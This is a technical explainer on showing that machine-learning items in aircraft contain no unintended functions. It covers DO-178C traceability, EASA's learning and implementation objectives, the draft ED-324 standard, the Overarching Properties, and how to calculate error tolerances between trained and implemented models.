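# Detecting unintended functions in machine-learning items: how to show that implementation adds no behaviour absent from the specification

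## Unintended functions and where they can enter a machine-learning item

An unintended function is behaviour of a finished item that no requirement calls for, whether or not it does harm. The idea comes from assurance for aircraft software and electronics, where an item is a piece of software or hardware that engineers install to meet stated requirements. The glossary of The Air Current, an aerospace news outlet, defines development assurance as the processes that give confidence that complex aircraft systems perform their intended function and are free of "unacceptable unintended behavior". The word "unacceptable" allows for extra behaviour that has no effect on safety, but a developer has to find such behaviour before anyone can judge it.

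A machine-learning item is a bounded piece of software or hardware that contains a machine-learning model and goes through its own assurance process. The model is often a neural network, which is a long series of multiplications and additions. A computer adjusts the constants in these operations, called weights, until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Engineers train the network on powerful computers, freeze it, and then use a series of software tools to rewrite it for a much smaller computer in the aircraft.

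The developer must then show that, after the rewriting, the model still performs as well as it did when engineers verified it, including on inputs that nobody has tried, and that the model in the aircraft has no behaviour that the verified model lacked. Developers of conventional avionics software must support the same two claims, and they have a settled way of doing so.

### How developers show that conventional software contains nothing extra

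The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which Europe publishes as ED-12C. Under this standard, the executable object code (the final program) must satisfy the requirements and provide "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality", as quoted by Parasoft (2017), a vendor of software-testing tools.

The argument begins with requirements, in which engineers write down what the software must do, first at a high level and then in enough detail to write code from. They link each requirement to the code that implements it and each line of code to the requirement that justifies it, so they can find requirements without code and code without requirements. This is called two-way traceability, and NASA's software engineering handbook describes its purpose as ensuring that "only what is required is developed".

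Testers then write tests from the requirements, not the code. In a conference paper on DO-178C, Chen describes checking that every requirement has tests of normal operation and robustness, and that every test traces back to a requirement. While the tests run, a tool records which parts of the code they execute. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* describes how reviewers use this record, called structural coverage, to look for code that the requirements-based tests never exercised.

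Such a gap needs an explanation, and the first one listed in NASA's *SWE-189*, a handbook page on coverage measurement, is a missing requirement. A test may also be missing, or the code may not belong in the program. Suppose a program must sound an alert below 500 feet, and a developer has left in a branch that silences the alert when a maintenance flag is set. No requirement mentions the flag, so no test sets it, and the coverage record shows that the branch never ran. A reviewer looks for a matching requirement and finds none. The team then either removes the branch or writes the requirement and tests it.

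This method gives confidence but not proof. Coverage reveals code that never ran, but it cannot reveal a line that gave the right answer for every tested value and would give a wrong answer for some other value. In hand-written code, reviewers can find some of these errors by comparing each line with its requirement.

### Why trained weights break the chain

A requirement may state that a system must detect runways, but no requirement explains why one weight in the twelfth layer is 0.137 and not 0.141. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the certification problem, traces the difficulty to the requirements themselves. No text can list every way a runway may look in every light, in all weather and through every imperfect sensor, so developers collect images, possibly millions of them, and rely on the data to complete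 the requirement. Training then produces a large arithmetic expression that no one can trace to a functional requirement. Traceability can therefore no longer show that the implementation is complete or that it contains nothing extra.

Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), a group of aerospace, rail and automotive engineers, explain in the white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* that data determine the behaviour of a machine-learning component, whereas instructions determine the behaviour of a classical one. Structural coverage measures which instructions the tests execute, so it provides little evidence about how a machine-learning component behaves. For example, a convolution, the basic operation of many image networks, can consist of four nested loops around a single line that multiplies an input by a weight and adds the product to a sum. Processing one image runs that line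 for every weight, so a single test case can reach 100 percent coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Researchers have proposed measures that count neurons instead of lines, but these measures need their own assessment.

The break in traceability lies between the requirements and the weights. Once the weights are frozen, each line of the convolution loop can be traced to the written definition of a convolution, and ordinary software methods apply to it. Much of the work on implementing machine learning for aircraft depends on this split. Engineers verify the trained model by its performance on data, then treat a description of that model as the specification for conventional software.

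The gap described in 2021 is still open. Slides (2025) from the committee drafting *ARP6983 / ED-324*, SAE International and EUROCAE's aviation standard for machine learning, repeat that the low-level design of a learned model does not trace directly to functional needs. The slides give a target publication date of June 2026, and EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists ED-324 as under development. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, also describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

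### From the trained model to the target

The trained model is the frozen network as it runs in a training framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. Engineers verify the network together with everything that computes it: the framework, libraries of fast numerical routines, drivers and the processor. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint study by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean, therefore warns against treating the trained model as a mathematical function. TensorFlow alone had more than 9,500 C++ source files in April 2021. Nobody has assured that software to aviation standards, and much of the layer beneath it is proprietary.

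Export takes the network out of the framework. An exporter removes what only training needs, such as gradient computation, and switches some operations out of training mode. For example, it must turn off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. The exporter then writes the network as a graph in which each node is an operation and each edge carries data from one operation to the next. The result is the model description, the unambiguous record of operations and weights from which implementation starts. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is a common format for it.

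Export can introduce errors because two tools may use the same name for slightly different operations. Cima and colleagues list the usual causes: the two versions of a convolution may handle unusual cases differently, a parameter or its default value may differ in meaning, or the input may arrive in another encoding. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) report in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* that the ONNX format lacks critical details in its definitions of some operations and does not specify what happens when a result exceeds the range of its number type. For example, a signed 8-bit integer ranges from −128 to 127 and cannot represent 127 + 1, so an implementer has to decide what the sum becomes.

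Optimisation comes next, or is mixed in with the other steps. Some optimisations preserve the mathematical function, such as fusing two operations into one to save memory traffic or replacing a constant expression with its value. Others, such as quantisation and pruning, change it. Quantisation stores or computes the numbers with fewer bits. Pruning removes weights that seem to contribute little, and engineers often follow it with more training, which changes the remaining weights too. Cima and colleagues observe that quantisation after training fundamentally changes the model and may invalidate properties that held for the original. Experiments are needed to determine how much the model changes in practice.

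A code generator then turns the description into source code, usually C, and a compiler turns the source code into instructions for the target processor. This stage can require manual changes, each of which can introduce a mistake. Valot and colleagues at Airbus Helicopters and the French research laboratory ONERA implemented two helicopter networks on an embedded PowerPC processor, and they always had to adjust the exported description to suit the operations that the code generators supported. None of the generators they considered supported the recurrent operation central to one network, which estimates aircraft weight, so they rebuilt that network by hand in a separate design tool and generated the code from there.

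The path ends with the implemented model, which is the network as it runs on the target hardware and software. EASA calls this the inference model.

### Why correct steps can still give different answers

Even a path without mistakes rarely reproduces the trained model bit for bit, because computers round numbers. A 32-bit floating-point number holds 24 significant binary digits, so the representable numbers around 100,000,000 lie 8 apart, and the computer rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000. As a result, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. The two expressions are mathematically equal, and the computer follows the rules of its arithmetic in both cases, but the order of operations changes the result.

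A neural network adds up long lists of products, and each tool along the implementation path may use a different order. A simple processor may add the products one by one, while a graphics processor (GPU) splits the list and adds the parts in parallel. Because of rounding, the order can change the result. The differences are usually small, since most sums in a network mix numbers of similar size, but if two classes have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one scores highest.

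Valot and colleagues set out four levels of detail for a description, the last of which requires two machines to agree exactly. Each level leaves less room for disagreement but takes more effort to reach. The first level gives the mathematical formulas. The second adds the number format and the treatment of results outside its range. The third adds the order of every elementary operation and the approximations used for functions such as the exponential. The fourth assigns each operation to particular hardware, which matters because a compiler can change a result without reordering anything. It may move an intermediate value from a wide register to memory, which rounds the value, or merge a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice.

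The discrepancy is the difference between the outputs of the trained model and the implemented model on the same input. Some discrepancy is normal, so an implementer has to show that it stays within a tolerance and justify that tolerance.

### Three places where unintended behaviour enters

Unintended functions can enter first during learning. Vidot and colleagues name poor data management, such as biased or mislabelled examples, and an inadequate learning process as causes of behaviour that the usual development activities can neither measure nor prevent. Delseny and colleagues divide the error in a learned function into three parts, which help explain this behaviour. The chosen family of functions may contain no good match for the task. The training data are only a sample, so the function that fits them best may not fit other data. The training algorithm may stop at a function that is not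 the best available. Any of these can make a network behave oddly in a small region of its inputs, before any tool has exported it.

Translation covers every step that produces a new version of the model: export, optimisation, code generation and compilation. An unintended function may enter here through a misread parameter, a faulty optimisation, a lossy number format or a tool that someone has tampered with.

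Finally, unintended functions can enter through the platform, because the same compiled network can behave differently depending on the libraries, drivers and processor that run it. Cima and colleagues give the example of cuDNN, an Nvidia library that can search for the fastest of several convolution routines. The choice depends on the hardware, and the routines may round differently. On parallel hardware, the order of additions can also vary from one run to the next. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that engineers cannot verify the fidelity of the implemented model by examining individual items in isolation, and that they have to assess it after integration into the wider system or software.

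Where a fault originates determines which evidence can reveal it. If translation or the platform introduced the fault, the trained model does not have it, so comparing the trained model with the implemented version on an input where they differ can expose it. If the network learned the fault, both versions have it and agree, so comparing them does not reveal it.

### A spike as a worked example

A very small network makes this concrete. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. Take three such units and combine them as follows:

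s(x) = (h/w) × [ReLU(x − a) − 2 ReLU(x − a − w) + ReLU(x − a − 2w)]

To the left of a, all three units output 0 and so does the sum. Between a and a + w only the first unit is active, and the sum climbs in a straight line to h. Between a + w and a + 2w the second unit pulls it down twice as steeply as the first pushes it up, and the sum returns to 0. To the right of a + 2w all three are active and cancel exactly:

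(x − a) − 2(x − a − w) + (x − a − 2w) = 0

The three units therefore add a triangular spike of height h between a and a + 2w, and nothing elsewhere. A larger network can contain such a group.

Let x run from 0 to 1, with a = 0.3, h = 1 and w = 0.0001. The spike then occupies one five-thousandth of the range. A thousand tests drawn uniformly at random from the range have about an 82 percent chance of all missing it. A coverage record would not reveal the spike either, because any single test to the right of it activates all three units, and their contributions to the output cancel there.

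If the network learned this spike, for instance from a few mislabelled examples, the model description contains it and a perfect implementation reproduces it. The discrepancy between the two is then 0 at every input, so even the most thorough comparison will correctly find no fault in the implementation.

Suppose instead that a fault in conversion changes the weight on the middle unit from −20,000 to −19,999, a change of one part in 20,000. The cancellation to the right of the spike fails and leaves a remainder of x − a − w. Near x = 0.8, the sum is about 0.5 instead of 0. This fault arises in translation and affects most of the range, so almost any comparison with the trained model would reveal it. A third case, in which the trained model has no spike and translation adds one, is harder to detect because the comparison must include a test inside an interval 0.0002 wide.

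The learned spike is present in the aircraft however it is classified, but whether it counts as an unintended function depends on the definition. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, has defined unintended behaviour as whatever the model outputs when the input lies outside the operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which the model must work. Under that definition, a learned spike at an input inside that domain is an error within the intended behaviour. Under the definition that opens this section, it is an unintended function because no requirement calls for it.

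### What the two claims require

The claim that nothing required is lost concerns properties that engineers established on the trained model. Generalisation is how well performance on known data carries over to new data from the operational design domain. Vidot and colleagues give the usual mathematical form of a guarantee:

Pr(|r − r̂| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Here r̂ is the average error on the sample and r is the average error over all possible data. The statement is that the two lie within ε of each other with a probability of at least 1 − δ over the choice of sample. ε depends on the complexity of the model and the number of examples. Stability means that small, ordinary changes to the input cause only small changes in the output. Robustness also requires this for abnormal inputs, such as noise, rare cases and readings from a failing sensor, although some authors use "robustness" for both.

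A network that contains the spike can generalise well, as measured by r, and still be grossly unstable in the spike's interval. The spike's average height over the whole range is h × w, or 0.0001, so it barely changes r. Its sides have a slope of h/w, or 10,000, so a shift of 0.0001 in the input can change the output by a full unit.

The same arithmetic applies to how closely the two versions must agree. Cima and colleagues rank the possible conditions from strongest to weakest: outputs that are equal at every input, within a small distance of each other at every input, or close only on average. If translation had added the spike, the average discrepancy would be 0.0001, and the implemented model would pass an average tolerance of 0.001. Average performance would barely change, so this kind of evidence could support the claim that nothing required was lost, but it could not show that nothing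 was added. To rule out an added spike, a developer needs a bound on the discrepancy at every input, or a reason to believe that the tools used in translation could not produce such a spike.

Even a bound that holds at every input uses the trained model as its reference. The engineer who writes or generates the code takes the model description as the specification, so a learned spike counts as specified behaviour, although the engineer who wrote the requirements would consider it unspecified. Evidence that the model has no such spike has to come from the training data, the learning process, or checks of the trained model against the requirements.

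## What certification guidance asks developers to show

EASA has set out what it expects from developers of machine-learning items, though not yet in a binding rule. Its latest finished document is a concept paper of March 2024, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, Issue 02. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems cooperate with one. The paper contains numbered objectives for the applicant, the company seeking approval. Most come with an "anticipated means of compliance", the evidence EASA currently expects to accept. Objectives labelled LM concern learning, and those labelled IMP concern implementation.

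### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to design and code, then up the right side, testing at each level until they check the finished product against the original requirements. For machine learning, both EASA and the committee drafting ED-324/ARP6983 use a W, which is two Vs side by side.

In the left V, the developer writes requirements for the data and the model, collects the data, trains the model and verifies it. The model description is at the middle peak. In the right V, the developer turns the description into software or hardware, verifies the implemented model, and checks the whole machine-learning item against its requirements.

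Most checks in the right V use the model description as their reference, so they cannot reveal a spike that the network learned. The final check against the item's requirements could find one, but engineers are likely to miss it again if they use the same kinds of test they used on the trained model.

### Settling the description and the tolerance

Objective LM-06 covers changes to a model after training, such as pruning and quantisation. The applicant documents each change that may affect the model's behaviour and assesses the effect. Developers usually compress a model so that it can run on the aircraft's small computer, but EASA places this work in the learning phase so that the applicant verifies the compressed model as well as the original.

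If quantisation adds a spike and the quantised network then becomes the model description, comparing the implemented model with that description will not reveal the spike. To find it, the applicant would have to compare the quantised network with the unquantised network. This is one way to assess the effect of quantisation under LM-06, but EASA does not prescribe it.

In LM-15, EASA asks the applicant to capture the description of the resulting model. EASA states this in a single sentence and gives no means of compliance. Either a set of mathematical formulas or a description that fixes the order of every addition would seem to satisfy LM-15, although the formulas leave an implementer far more room to produce different outputs.

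Implementation starts with IMP-01, under which the applicant writes requirements for converting and optimising the model, its performance on the test data, and its running time and memory use on the target. The applicant must also state the tolerances for comparing the implemented model's outputs with the trained model's.

EASA does not specify a figure for the tolerance or a way to measure it. An applicant could limit the largest discrepancy over all inputs, the largest discrepancy in a test, or the average discrepancy. An added spike over a narrow range of inputs can pass a limit on the average but fail a limit on the largest discrepancy over all inputs, so the choice of measure can decide whether added behaviour counts as a failure. Under IMP-02, the applicant must validate the description and these requirements, and so must justify the chosen limit, for example by calculating how large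 the error can be before the model misses its performance limits.

IMP-03 concerns derived requirements, which arise from design decisions rather than from a higher-level requirement. For example, an implementer may decide that 127 + 1 will give 127 in signed 8-bit arithmetic. No system requirement specifies this behaviour, so the implementer records it as a derived requirement and passes it to the engineers who assess safety. They can then assess extra behaviour that somebody chose, but a mistake in a converter produces no derived requirement because nobody knows about it.

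### Changing the model without changing its behaviour

Under IMP-04, the applicant identifies every conversion and optimisation of the trained model and validates its effect on behaviour and performance. For each step, EASA expects the applicant to describe the tools and hardware involved, validate any assumptions or limitations, and confirm that they foresee no impact on the model's behaviour. For optimisations, the applicant takes the tolerances from IMP-01 into account when confirming this. An optimisation that does affect behaviour or performance has to go back to the learning phase, under LM-06.

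EASA gives two examples of optimisations that an applicant may make during implementation. One is the choice of arithmetic, such as a fixed-point format, which stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 1/256, a weight of 0.137 becomes 35/256, or about 0.1367. The other is the Winograd family of algorithms for convolution. One of these algorithms computes two neighbouring outputs of a three-weight filter with four multiplications instead of six, because it adds and subtracts inputs before multiplying. The outputs would be the same in exact arithmetic, but the intermediate numbers differ and so round differently.

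The fixed-point example is hard to distinguish from quantisation, which EASA names under LM-06 as something that may affect behaviour, because both can replace a weight with a nearby number that takes fewer bits. In practice, the distinction has to depend on the tolerance. If the tolerance is wide, an applicant can treat a coarse number format as an implementation detail, but if it is narrow, the applicant has to take the same format back to the learning phase and verify the model again.

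IMP-04 also depends on what an engineer can foresee. An engineer can foresee rounding and the documented limits of an exporter, but not a bug that swaps two parameters for one unusual layer. They could honestly confirm that they foresaw no impact even though the bug was present, and only the later verification could expose it.

IMP-05 refers the applicant to existing aviation guidance for the step from the transformed model to code or circuits. This guidance includes AMC 20-115D (EASA's document on applying ED-12C) for software and similar documents for electronic hardware and multicore processors. EASA expects the software guidance to need additions on topics such as memory management. It also acknowledges that the hardware guidance does not cover graphics processors and other AI accelerators, whose parallel operations can interfere with each other in complex ways or run in a varying order.

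### Repeating the verification on the implemented model

After implementation, the applicant repeats much of the work already done on the trained model. The objectives pair up as follows.

| What the applicant verifies | Trained model | Implemented model |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on the test data | LM-09 | IMP-08 |
| Behaviour against requirements | LM-10 | IMP-11 |
| Stability under ordinary disturbances | LM-12 | IMP-09 |
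| Robustness in adverse conditions | LM-13 | IMP-10 |
| Generalisation bounds | LM-14 | No counterpart |
| Completeness of the verification | LM-16 | IMP-12 |

For IMP-08, the applicant measures the implemented model's performance on the test data, explains any divergence from the trained model's result and passes the figures to the safety assessment. An overall score can stay the same even when individual answers change. If translation causes 50 new errors among 10,000 test images and corrects 50 old ones, the error rate is unchanged, although the model now gives different answers on 100 images. An applicant who compares only the two error rates has no divergence to explain.

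For both the trained and the implemented model, EASA suggests robustness checks that include edge cases and inputs from outside the operational design domain. It suggests adversarial cases, which are inputs constructed to make the model fail, only for the trained model. An applicant can still run them on the implemented model, and doing so would be sensible because a search for bad inputs can reach parts of the input space that ordinary test data miss.

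The missing counterpart to LM-14 matters more, because generalisation is the property behind the claim that performance on new inputs has not degraded. One classical bound that EASA quotes has this form:

G < √([d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)] / N)

G is the gap between the model's performance on its training data and on new data, N is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The VC dimension, d, measures the complexity of a family of models as the largest number of examples it can label in every possible way. With d at one million, N at ten million and δ at 0.01, the bound on G is about 0.55, which is far too loose to be useful for an error rate. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data. It points instead to bounds from the testing phase, which don't depend on the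 model's complexity but need a large test set.

Bounds from test data can apply directly to the implemented model. If engineers draw 10,000 independent test cases at random from the conditions of operation, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the model's true error rate lies within about 0.016 of the measured rate with 99 percent confidence. The test under IMP-08 could therefore provide evidence of generalisation on the target, although EASA does not ask for it in those terms. The test data must be fresh. EASA warns that reworking a model after verification may invalidate the test set, and the same problem would arise if engineers tried several number formats and kept the one that scored best on that set.

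Without such a bound, the case for generalisation depends largely on objective IMP-06, under which the applicant verifies that no transformation has "adversely altered the defined model properties". The applicant first lists the properties to preserve, and EASA expects that checking them will require specific methods, such as mathematical proof.

How much IMP-06 can show depends on which properties the applicant lists. If the list contains only accuracy and stability under sensor noise, the applicant needs to show only that implementation has preserved those two properties. An added spike in the output over a narrow range of inputs could leave both almost unchanged. If the applicant also lists agreement with the trained model within a stated tolerance at every input in the operational design domain, the applicant must provide evidence that translation has added no deviation larger than that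 tolerance. The objective allows this stronger claim but does not require it.

Under IMP-07, the applicant identifies how the hardware and software used for training differ from those used to verify the implemented model, including differences in mathematical libraries, and assesses how these might affect the model. The objective does not apply if the applicant verifies all the model's properties on the target. Testing on the target removes the need to argue that two numerical libraries behave alike, but a small aircraft computer may take a long time to process a large test set.

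IMP-11 completes the sequence with tests against the requirements in at least two environments. In the first, the item runs on its target platform. In the second, it also connects to representative versions of the rest of its subsystem, including the sensors that feed it directly.

### What counts towards the absence of unintended behaviour

EASA addresses unintended behaviour most directly in a short part of the concept paper called "data and learning verification of verification". At this stage the applicant checks that the earlier checks were complete, which EASA says supports "confidence in the absence of unintended behaviour". Three objectives contribute to this confidence.

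Under DM-08, the applicant reassesses the operational design domain and confirms that the data sets meet their requirements and that the test data cover the whole domain. Under LM-16, the applicant confirms that the tests of the trained model were correct and covered every requirement, and that the stability checks covered the whole domain. IMP-12 asks for similar confirmation for the finished item, but its list of activities omits the check on stability test coverage. EASA adds that explanations of how the model works strengthen the case, and it asks applicants to deactivate unused functions in models bought from a supplier.

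Both LM-16 and IMP-12 include performance tests that cover all pairs of parameters in the operational design domain. Suppose a runway detector has four parameters (distance, time of day, visibility and runway surface), each divided into five ranges. There are 625 possible combinations, but 25 well-chosen cases can cover every pair of ranges from different parameters. Any three parameters have 125 combinations, of which 25 cases can cover at most 25, so a developer could meet the criterion while leaving at least 80 percent of the three-way combinations untested. A real test set would contain many more images and would cover many of these combinations by chance, but the criterion does not require it. The criterion also does not address faults confined to a narrow interval within one range.

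Like the argument for conventional software, these activities use requirements, tests and coverage, but they lack its traceability. EASA relies instead on coverage of the operating conditions, which shows the conditions in which engineers have checked the behaviour and found it acceptable. This evidence supports confidence, as conventional testing does, but on a weaker basis.

Direct comparison of the trained model's outputs with those of the implemented model falls under the tolerances of IMP-01 and the preserved properties of IMP-06, not under the activities of IMP-12. A reviewer of a claim that implementation added no behaviour would therefore need the evidence for IMP-01 and IMP-06 as well as the completeness checks.

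### Bought models and new hardware

Applicants may also buy a model that someone else trained. If the supplier delivers a trained model, the applicant still has to transform it for the target, and all of IMP-01 to IMP-11 apply. If the supplier delivers a finished library already verified on a target, EASA drops IMP-01 to IMP-05 but keeps IMP-06, which concerns properties that the transformation should have preserved.

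For such a library, EASA also drops LM-15 and most of the objectives for verifying the trained model. The applicant may then have neither a trained model nor a model description to compare with the library. IMP-06 still formally applies, but an applicant could hardly demonstrate it without the supplier's records. The applicant could still test the library against the requirements, but those tests would not distinguish learned behaviour from behaviour added in translation.

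When an applicant moves an approved model to new hardware, the earlier version is available as a reference. EASA expects no new data collection or labelling in this case, but it does expect the applicant to revisit the architecture and any derived requirements and to verify the item's requirements again.

### Drafts since 2024

In June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The announcement (EASA, 2026) lists reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems among the additions. Level 3 covers advanced automation, where the person may be remote or absent. The announcement mentions no change to the objectives for implementation. Issue 02 remains the finished version until EASA finalises Issue 03.

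The other document, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, would turn guidance into regulation. EASA uses these notices to consult on new rules, and this one is dated 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the part of the EU's AI Act that sets requirements for high-risk systems. The main change for implementation so far is therefore that an applicant may in future have to satisfy specifications and not only follow a concept paper. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that the comment period had closed in March, that EASA's responses were still pending and that a second proposal would cover individual areas of aviation.

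The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* draws on EASA's guidance to fill gaps that the regulator sees in existing certification rules. A special condition adds requirements for a novel feature that the ordinary rules do not adequately cover.

The industry standard, ED-324, has missed its June 2026 target. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, an October 2026 paper on AI in safety-critical engineering, reports the same status as of 2 October. EUROCAE does not expect the supporting information and the report on use cases until June 2027.

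The draft is narrower than EASA's concept paper. Its first issue covers only supervised learning, in which the training examples come with correct answers, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. It also excludes the most critical uses. In aviation, a hazard assessment sets the development assurance level, from A to E, according to the worst effect a failure could have. Level A corresponds to a catastrophic failure, B to a hazardous one and C to a major one, which might considerably increase the crew's workload. The committee limits the draft to level C and below, with equivalent limits for air traffic systems on the ground.

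SAE International and EUROCAE justify the restriction by the uncertainty of a new technology. The restriction reduces the damage that an undiscovered function could do, but it does not make such a function easier to find. The committee says it aims to "limit development errors and unintended behaviors at the system level", which is a more modest goal than showing that there are none. A developer who wants to use a neural network in a function whose failure could destroy the aircraft will therefore need some other basis for approval, even after the first issue appears.

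### The Overarching Properties

US regulators have leaned towards learning from individual projects. An applicant brings a concrete system to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the two sides settle open questions in issue papers, which record a certification problem and its resolution. The FAA has also backed an alternative to detailed process standards for aircraft systems in general, called the Overarching Properties. Under this approach, an applicant argues that the product has three properties:

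- **Intent:** the written definition of the intended behaviour correctly and completely captures what people want the system to do.
- **Correctness:** the implementation does what that definition requires, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the implementation that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

A developer can show innocuity without removing the extra parts. In conventional software, for example, a developer could leave an unused diagnostic routine in the program and argue that nothing in flight can activate it.

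The learned spike shows how these properties might apply to a network. If the definition of the intended behaviour specifies the output for every input between 0 and 1, the spike is a wrong output and counts against correctness. If the definition leaves that region open, the spike falls under innocuity. An applicant could therefore move faults from correctness to innocuity by writing a vague definition, but that definition would be incomplete, which counts against intent.

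If the spike does fall under innocuity, one argument that it is harmless is that it is too brief to have an effect. If the input changes by 0.01 per second, it crosses the spike's interval of 0.0002 in 0.02 seconds. A downstream system that ignores any change in output lasting less than half a second would not act on it. This argument works even if nobody has found the spike, as long as all unrequired behaviour lasts less than half a second. It fails if the input can stop at 0.3001, near the peak, because the false output would then persist. The applicant would have to show that the input cannot stop there, or add a separate monitor that detects the wrong output and takes over.

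It is also difficult to identify a "part" of a neural network that the definition does not require. The spike comes from three units, but in a larger network the same units may contribute to correct outputs for other inputs. An applicant could not remove them or argue about them separately, as a programmer could with an unused routine. The innocuity argument for a network has to address its behaviour over a range of inputs, or whether the surrounding system can tolerate wrong outputs.

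### Comparing the two approaches

EASA's objectives list the activities an applicant should perform, and a reviewer can check each one. This is useful for a new technology, where neither side has much experience of what goes wrong. For example, an applicant is less likely to forget the platform's numerical libraries because they are listed in IMP-07. However, an applicant can complete every activity using a loose tolerance and only a few properties, and still miss a narrow added behaviour.

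The Overarching Properties require the applicant to argue directly that any extra behaviour is acceptable, and allow whatever evidence suits the system. This helps when a network's outputs pass through a simple, well-tested monitor, because the monitor may provide better evidence than more tests of the network. The three properties do not specify how much evidence is enough, so two reviewers could reach different conclusions about the same argument, and an applicant may not know until late in the project whether a regulator will accept it.

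The approaches differ less in practice than in wording. The UK CAA notes that EASA's framework includes a separate component for mitigating risks that remain after verification. In the draft ED-324 process, a model can qualify with open problem reports, which record known faults that the developer has not fixed. Both provisions allow imperfect behaviour if its consequences are acceptable. Conversely, an applicant using the Overarching Properties could present the results of IMP-06 to IMP-08 as evidence of correctness.

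The two approaches differ more on behaviour that nobody has found. Under EASA's approach, confidence comes mainly from how broadly the applicant has searched. An innocuity argument can instead rely on containment, which protects against an undiscovered function whether the network learned it or translation added it. However, containment does not show that the implemented model matches the trained one, so an applicant who relies on the trained model's verified performance still has to establish how far the two can differ.

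## Calculating how much error an implementation may add

EASA asks the applicant to state a tolerance but gives no way to calculate one. Valot and colleagues, the Airbus Helicopters and ONERA team that implemented two helicopter networks, propose calculating it from the performance limits that the trained model already meets. Engineers can use the model's margin under each limit to work out how far the implemented model's outputs may differ from the trained model's without breaking any limit.

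### Three routes to the same claim

A developer can rerun all the trained model's checks on the target and correct the implementation if it fails any. This requires no theory, but the developer needs all the labelled test data again. It also compares the implemented model only with the correct answers, so it can miss changes that cancel out in an overall score.

Exact replication avoids the second round of checks, because an implemented model that matches the trained model's output bit for bit on every input has every property of the trained model. To achieve this, engineers would have to work out how the training framework performs each operation and reproduce that on the target. Valot and colleagues consider this very costly, and the result would apply to only one version of a framework that changes regularly. It may also be impossible in practice. Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti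 compared their own code with PyTorch in *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023), but could not find out which convolution algorithm PyTorch was using. They suspected an undocumented rule that picks the fastest algorithm for the hardware.

Valot and colleagues propose an approach between these two. The implemented model may differ from the trained model, but only by an amount small enough to guarantee that it still meets every performance limit. Engineers then check the size of the difference, which they can do without knowing the correct answers.

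### Budget and margin

For an input x, f(x) is the correct answer, T(x) is the trained model's output and I(x) is the implemented model's output. A metric summarises the errors on a set of inputs as one number, such as the average error, and the designer sets a limit R for each metric. Under the definition Valot and colleagues use, an implementation preserves the semantics if it implements the model description and meets every limit that the trained model met.

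This is looser than the reading by Gauffriau and colleagues, who take the draft aviation standard to require that the target exactly reproduce the trained model's execution. Under the looser definition, individual answers may change as long as the overall score stays within its limit. However, the method relies on a stronger condition that does restrict individual outputs:

If M(T) ≤ R − g, and |I(x) − T(x)| ≤ ε for every x, then M(I) ≤ R.

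M(T) and M(I) are the metric's values for the trained and implemented models. The error margin, ε, is the largest discrepancy allowed in any output. The budget, g, is the part of the limit that the trained model must leave for the implementation. For metrics where a higher value is better, the inequalities for M are reversed. Each metric needs its own formula relating ε to g, and the implementer must stay within the smallest resulting margin.

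The formula for the largest error is the simplest. The implemented model's error at x is the discrepancy plus the trained model's error:

I(x) − f(x) = [I(x) − T(x)] + [T(x) − f(x)]

By the triangle inequality, the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes, so

|I(x) − f(x)| ≤ |I(x) − T(x)| + |T(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε + E

where E is the trained model's largest error. The implemented model therefore meets the limit whenever ε ≤ R − E. With a limit of 1.0 and a largest error of 0.55, the outputs may move by 0.45. If the trained model's largest error already equals the limit, the margin is 0 and this argument works only for an exact copy.

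Averaging the same inequality over all inputs shows that the margin for the mean absolute error is R minus the trained model's mean absolute error. The same reasoning gives the margin for the bias, or average signed error, because changing each output by at most ε changes the average by at most ε. One worked example in the paper prints the largest error instead of the bias, but the published margins use the bias, as the derivation requires.

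### Margins for classifiers and detectors

A classifier produces a score for each class and chooses the class with the highest score. If the implementation can change each score by up to ε, it can change a correct answer only if the gap between the correct class's score and the next-highest score is at most 2ε.

Suppose a classifier labels 930 of 1,000 test images correctly and the lower limit is 920, so the implementation may lose ten correct answers. Engineers can sort the 930 gaps by size and set the margin just below half of the eleventh smallest, so that at most ten correct answers can change. Valot and colleagues instead calculate the worst possible accuracy for several values of the margin, ε, and interpolate to find the value at which that accuracy equals the limit.

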